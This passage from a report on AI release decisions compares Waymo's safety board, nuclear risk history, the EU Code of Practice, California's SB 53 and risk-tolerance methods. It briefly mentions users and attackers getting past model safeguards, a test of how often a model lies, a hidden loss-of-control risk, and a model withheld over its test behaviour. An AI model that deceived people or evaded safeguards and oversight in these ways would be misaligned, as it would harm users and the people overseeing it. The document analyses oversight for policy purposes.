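| Rules of the road | Test scenarios and rates of violations | Minimum scores and targets, plus a review of selected events |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Qualitative analysis against targets |
| Risk management | Known problems that still pose more than a "very low" risk | Review and approval of each one, with deadlines |

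Several criteria are therefore partly or mainly qualitative. Some, such as risk management, depend on whether staff have completed a process as well as on how the car drives. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation but didn't include them in the paper. Favarò and colleagues write that the industry and regulators should agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks.

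Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on how a new release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets, so it has to consider what counts as good enough before it sees the results. None of the twelve criteria automatically takes priority over the rest, and the board rarely treats one failed indicator as proof that the risk is unreasonable, although a single event has blocked a whole release.

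Waymo combines the results by judgement because it doesn't think anyone can yet calculate a single total for such different risks. This leaves room for motivated reasoning. As with OpenAI's indicative thresholds, an outsider can't tell how often the board approves a release that has missed a target. Waymo also wrote the papers itself, so they are better evidence of its procedures than of how the board behaves under pressure to launch. But the board receives feedback that advisers at an AI company often lack. After a launch, Waymo compares the cars' performance with its predictions, and if the board has been too lenient, there may be more collisions than predicted.

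The board can also approve a release on a small scale. Suppose engineers are unsure whether new software will have one minor collision per million miles or four. If the board allows only 100,000 miles at first, it can expect at most 0.4 collisions before reviewing the evidence. Or it can limit the software to certain cities or weather. Heron's developer could similarly start with a few hundred customers, which would help it find common faults but would be less reassuring about biological weapons.

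New criteria at Waymo usually begin as additional information for the board. They become part of the formal review only after specialists have examined how well they work. An AI company could similarly report a new test's results for three releases before setting a limit, which would give sceptical specialists time to find leaked answers or other faults. They might then accept the limit more readily, but the company would have no limit on the danger the test measures during those three releases.

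General-purpose models have no baseline as clear as a careful human driver, and the worst attacks are too rare to provide one. Several proposals would apply engineers' risk methods to these models anyway, but their supporters will have to estimate many of the probabilities from much weaker evidence than Waymo has.

### What changed engineers' minds

Accidents helped to change attitudes at NASA and in nuclear power, and the inquiries that followed made the lessons explicit. Feynman publicised two estimates that had coexisted within NASA. The inquiries into Three Mile Island pointed the NRC back to a method that it had recently warned its staff to treat with caution. Without these inquiries, regulators might have just added more traditional rules.

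Better data also made the numbers more credible. The AEC's early estimates failed partly because reactors had little operating history. Waymo's engineers can compare their simulations with the company's driving record and with data on human drivers. A company trying to estimate the chance that Heron will cause a catastrophe has little such data, so it is closer to the AEC in 1965 than to Waymo.

Keeping a role for judgement probably made the estimates easier to accept. Nuclear engineers did not have to give up defence in depth, and Waymo's leaders can still hold back software that meets its targets. The experiments with adjustable formulas also suggest this, although the NRC and Waymo don't let their staff ignore the numbers altogether.

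Who produces the estimate, and why, may also matter. AEC leaders hoped Rasmussen's study would persuade the public that reactors were safe. Wellock thinks risk assessment became more useful once analysts were free from the pressure to promote reactors and could concentrate on making them safer. A company that both sells Heron and estimates its risk faces similar pressure.

These histories can't show which influence was decisive. In nuclear power, Congress abolished the AEC, operating experience grew, analytical methods improved and a reactor melted down, all within a few years. No one can know whether the NRC would have accepted numerical criteria without the accident. All three cases also ended with some acceptance of numerical criteria, so they reveal little about fields where engineers have continued to reject them.

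## Laws, ratings and outside review that ask AI developers for explicit criteria

Developers that would rather keep their release criteria vague may have to explain them if outsiders demand it. The European Union and California now ask the largest AI companies to write down how they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and independent researchers have proposed ways to grade what the companies write. The AI rules mostly let developers choose their own safety objectives, whereas American nuclear regulators set numerical ones themselves.

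### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale risks to public health, security and fundamental rights. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to do this. Developers can sign and follow the code to demonstrate compliance, although doing so isn't conclusive proof.

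*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final rules on safety. For each of the main systemic risks, a developer must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin, and releases the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

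The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment, that the testers may have failed to draw out everything it can do, or that users may get round the safeguards. If Heron's developer thought better prompting could add 8 points to the model's score on the written test, it might lower its limit from 60% to 52%. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

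The Code therefore sets firm requirements for what happens when a risk is unacceptable, but lets each developer define "unacceptable". A developer may also revise its criteria. It must record what it changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days, but the rules on updates don't prohibit changing the criteria after a disappointing test result.

### How the wording on numbers changed

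The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, would have had developers use a common scale where possible. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, dropped the common scale.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | On a "fixed and comparable scale" across developers where possible | No common scale | Measurable, but each developer defines its own |
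| Risk estimates | Quantitative or qualitative, as appropriate | Quantitative "where possible and appropriate" | Quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative |
| Performance indicators | Percentages, many with targets | None | None |

The drafters dropped the common scale because it conflicted with the freedom they had given developers to define tiers in different ways. Most of the performance indicators had measured paperwork. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a developer had defined and explained an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. A developer could have met that target with careless definitions. The drafters removed another indicator, on gathering background information, because it was "vulnerable to specification gaming". Practitioners raised the same worry about fairness checklists, citing Goodhart's law.

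The third draft was the most demanding of the three on risk estimates. For the most important risks, developers would have had to make their best efforts to provide numerical indicators of how close a model was to each tier, such as "our model has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses". Under the final Code, a developer may instead rate a risk "moderate" or "critical". The final text includes no explanation for the change.

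It is hard to tell who wanted less quantification, because the drafters' summaries usually attribute requests to "stakeholders" without separating companies from campaigners. The drafters received 354 responses to their survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. Some respondents wanted tiers to be optional where they didn't suit the risk. Others said that outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to forecast than capabilities. The drafters accepted both points.

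Respondents also objected to a rule in the first draft requiring developers to give the AI Office the same safety report they used internally. They called this onerous and said it would harm internal decisions. For example, a company's lawyers might insist on approving research into a model's risks before staff could begin it. The drafters replaced the rule with a requirement to include the reasoning behind the developer's decision. This may protect candid discussion inside a company, but it also lets the company defend its decision in a different document from the one it used to make it.

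Public critics of the third draft were often more concerned about which risks it covered. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the list of risks every developer must assess left out discrimination and threats to privacy. The second draft had listed large-scale illegal discrimination, but had mentioned privacy only among additional risks to consider. The omission also affected release criteria, because the third draft required tiers only for listed risks. In its comments on the draft, the AI company Hugging Face welcomed the risk acceptance criteria because they would make release decisions more open, but it was concerned that transparency requirements had weakened overall.

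### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The law covers frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law*. They must describe the thresholds they use to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. After materially changing a framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. When they release a model, they must also report whether it reached any of the thresholds and whether third parties helped assess it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

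None of the law's numbers is a release criterion. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't limit how probable such an incident may be. A developer could publish a framework and release its model whether it put the chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

But SB 53 does require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This makes a company's published commitments legally enforceable and gives it more reason to keep them vague, since the state could prove a breach of a 60% limit much more easily than a breach of a promise to give novices "no significant help". Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for companies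 of this size, so they may worry more about bad publicity.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the Californian law with a version of New York's RAISE Act that defined the relevant harms more narrowly. Under that version, a developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of those activities that the developer could reasonably have prevented. Such tests are familiar to courts, but they don't specify an acceptable level of risk either. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so nobody could observe its effect on releases by late 2026.

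### Grading the frameworks

Outsiders can also pressure developers by comparing their frameworks in public. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 more specific indicators. They hope companies will improve their frameworks to avoid poor grades or to look more responsible than their competitors.

For credibility, graders using the rubric ask whether a framework gives a clear causal explanation of how its thresholds, tests and safeguards will keep risk acceptable, and whether evidence supports it. For robustness, they look for safety margins, overlapping safeguards, attempts to find the framework's weak points, and regular revision. Using numbers does not in itself earn a better grade. xAI's old limit of a 50% lie rate on MASK would probably have received a poor grade for credibility because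 the test was so indirectly linked to a loss of control, and a well-argued framework without numerical limits could have received a better one.

Graders using the rubric must rely on holistic judgement themselves. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may have trouble telling the six grades apart, and that the rubric weights the criteria equally when they probably aren't equally important. They did not grade any company, but they suggest surveying outside researchers, holding workshops where graders can revise their grades after discussion, or hiring auditors with access to confidential information.

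SaferAI, a research organisation that assesses developers' risk management, has been more insistent on numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by SaferAI and another by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Both found that developers' frameworks lacked a well-defined limit on acceptable risk, quantitative or semi-quantitative risk assessments, and a systematic way to identify risks. The paper also reports that, as of February 2025, no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate.

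Most of that paper's contributors work at SaferAI, so the organisation is judging companies against an approach it also promotes. Readers can easily check SaferAI's finding that the frameworks lack numbers. The missing numbers make the frameworks worse only if someone can produce risk estimates good enough to use.

### From a risk limit to a test score

Campos and colleagues describe how a developer could derive its test limits from a limit on harm, drawing on methods from aviation and nuclear power:

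1. Set a risk threshold, which they call a *risk tolerance*. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
2. Break each route to harm into steps, and have experts estimate the probability of each one from test results and other evidence.
3. Choose a *key risk indicator*, such as a score on a set of tasks, that shows when the model has become more dangerous.
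4. Calculate how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches that score. The measure of this is the *key control indicator*.
5. Stop development if the safeguards can't meet the required standard.

To see how the calculation works, suppose Heron's developer sets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year for a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Let *N* be the number of people who try to use Heron for such an attack each year, *s* the share of them who get past its safeguards, and *q* the chance that Heron's help then leads to a successful attack. When the risk is small, it is approximately:

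risk per year = *N* × *s* × *q*

Experts estimate that 20 people a year will try, and that *q* is 1 in 1,000 for a model that scores 60% on the written test. The largest acceptable value of *s* is then 0.0001/(20 × 0.001), or 0.005, which means that no more than 1 attacker in 200 may get past the safeguards. If Heron scored 75% and the experts raised *q* to 4 in 1,000, the limit would tighten to 1 in 800. A higher score would require better safeguards, but it wouldn't automatically block the release.

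The weakness is in the estimates. If *N* and *q* could each be four times too high or too low, the risk at the limit of 1 in 200 could be anywhere from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 625 per year. If the errors are independent, both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. The errors then combine to a factor of about 4^√2, or 7, which gives a likely range of roughly 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 1,400.

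The developer could use this range to choose a safety margin. To stay within its tolerance even at the upper end of the range, it would need safeguards seven times as strong, so that only 1 attacker in 1,400 got through. But by the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 4,200 independent attackers, all of whom failed. A company can automate some attacks, but it can't recruit thousands of skilled human teams for each release.

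The experts may also have missed a route to harm, and no range around *N* and *q* would account for that. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long documents. Its developers might have assessed only what it learned in training, while users could make it more dangerous by supplying the missing information. The researchers recommend open-ended testing to find such gaps, then revising the risk model. They also acknowledge that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice developers can mainly adjust how capable their models are.

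The calculation still has an advantage over an unexplained vote by Heron's specialists, because a critic can dispute one assumption at a time. Someone who expects 200 attackers a year instead of 20 can work out that the safeguards must hold against all but 1 in 2,000. Campos and colleagues also want regulators, not companies, to set the tolerance through a democratic process. A company could then no longer choose a tolerance that favours it, though it would still strongly influence the estimates.

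### What outside reviewers can do

A developer can let outsiders check its judgement without reducing it to a number, as long as it writes down its reasons. Suppose Heron's specialists discount its score of 62% because a fifth of the test had leaked, and report that Heron scored 51% on new questions. A reviewer can look for the leaked answers and repeat the test. If the minutes say only that the panel was "comfortable with the overall risk", the reviewer has no evidence to look for and no test to repeat. METR could identify the problem with Anthropic's staff survey because it had seen how Anthropic worded the answers.

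The EU Code requires much of the material a reviewer would need. Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. Such a condition works as a preset test even without a number. For example, Heron's developer might write that its argument depends on the outside tester's trick no longer working. If anyone got the trick to work again, the company would need to reconsider.

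The report must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Five samples can show a reviewer what a test looks like, but a reviewer can't learn much from them about how often something goes wrong. Even a fault affecting 45% of outputs would have about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of not appearing in five random samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

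The Code gives outside evaluators some power to publish their findings. After release, a developer must give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. However, the developer writes the criteria for selecting these evaluators, and 30 business days is about six weeks, which is long enough for millions of people to start using the model.

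Under the Code, a developer must explain whether and how evaluators' findings influenced its decision, but it can release a model against their advice. The AI Act gives the European Commission, not evaluators, the power to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Evaluators can influence a release mainly by giving the Commission evidence or by embarrassing the company.

Many experts would like outsiders to have a larger role. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it effectively, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. The survey measured expert opinion and did not test how well audits work.

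In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, universities and civil society should help set the thresholds as well as check whether models cross them. They compare AI with food and medicine, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of safety. They also doubt that industry bodies can provide independent oversight when the leading developers fund them almost entirely. If outsiders set the threshold, a company could no longer choose one it knew its next model would pass. But the outsiders would face the same shortage of evidence about which test scores are dangerous.

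### Evidence of an effect

Outside demand has probably led more companies to publish frameworks. Alaga and colleagues counted four companies with frameworks in 2024, when 13 others had promised at the Seoul summit to publish theirs by February 2025. METR had counted twelve by the end of 2025. Some companies might have followed the first four anyway, but a public promise with a deadline plausibly explains much of the increase.

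There is less evidence that these demands lead developers to set numerical criteria. Neither California's law nor the EU Code required xAI's two numerical criteria, so the company could drop them in June 2026 and adopt some of the Code's terms instead. The AI Office may know more than the public does, because developers who sign the Code must give the Office unredacted copies of their frameworks.

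A published threshold can also affect what a company does without stopping a release. According to Newman and colleagues, Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and said it had accelerated work on safeguards. The model was already available, and Google had set the threshold itself, so this is at most evidence that explicit criteria can prompt preparation. It doesn't show that a law or a poor grade would have had the same effect.

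Even if a company delayed a model after a new law took effect, the law might not be the reason. OpenAI was subject to California's law when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but it cited the model's behaviour in its own tests. Comparing companies above and below California's revenue limit would help only a little, because so few are above it. European launch dates could be more informative. If developers regularly released models elsewhere first and added safeguards before offering them in Europe, the EU's AI rules would be a likely cause, although privacy and competition law can also delay European launches.

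The AI Office is in the best position to find out how often outside evaluators affect release decisions. Each report it receives under the Code must describe how the developer decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The Office could count how often evaluators' findings led a developer to delay a release or strengthen its safeguards, and publish the totals without naming companies. It would also need to ask about models that developers decided not to release, since the Code requires a report only before a model goes on the market.
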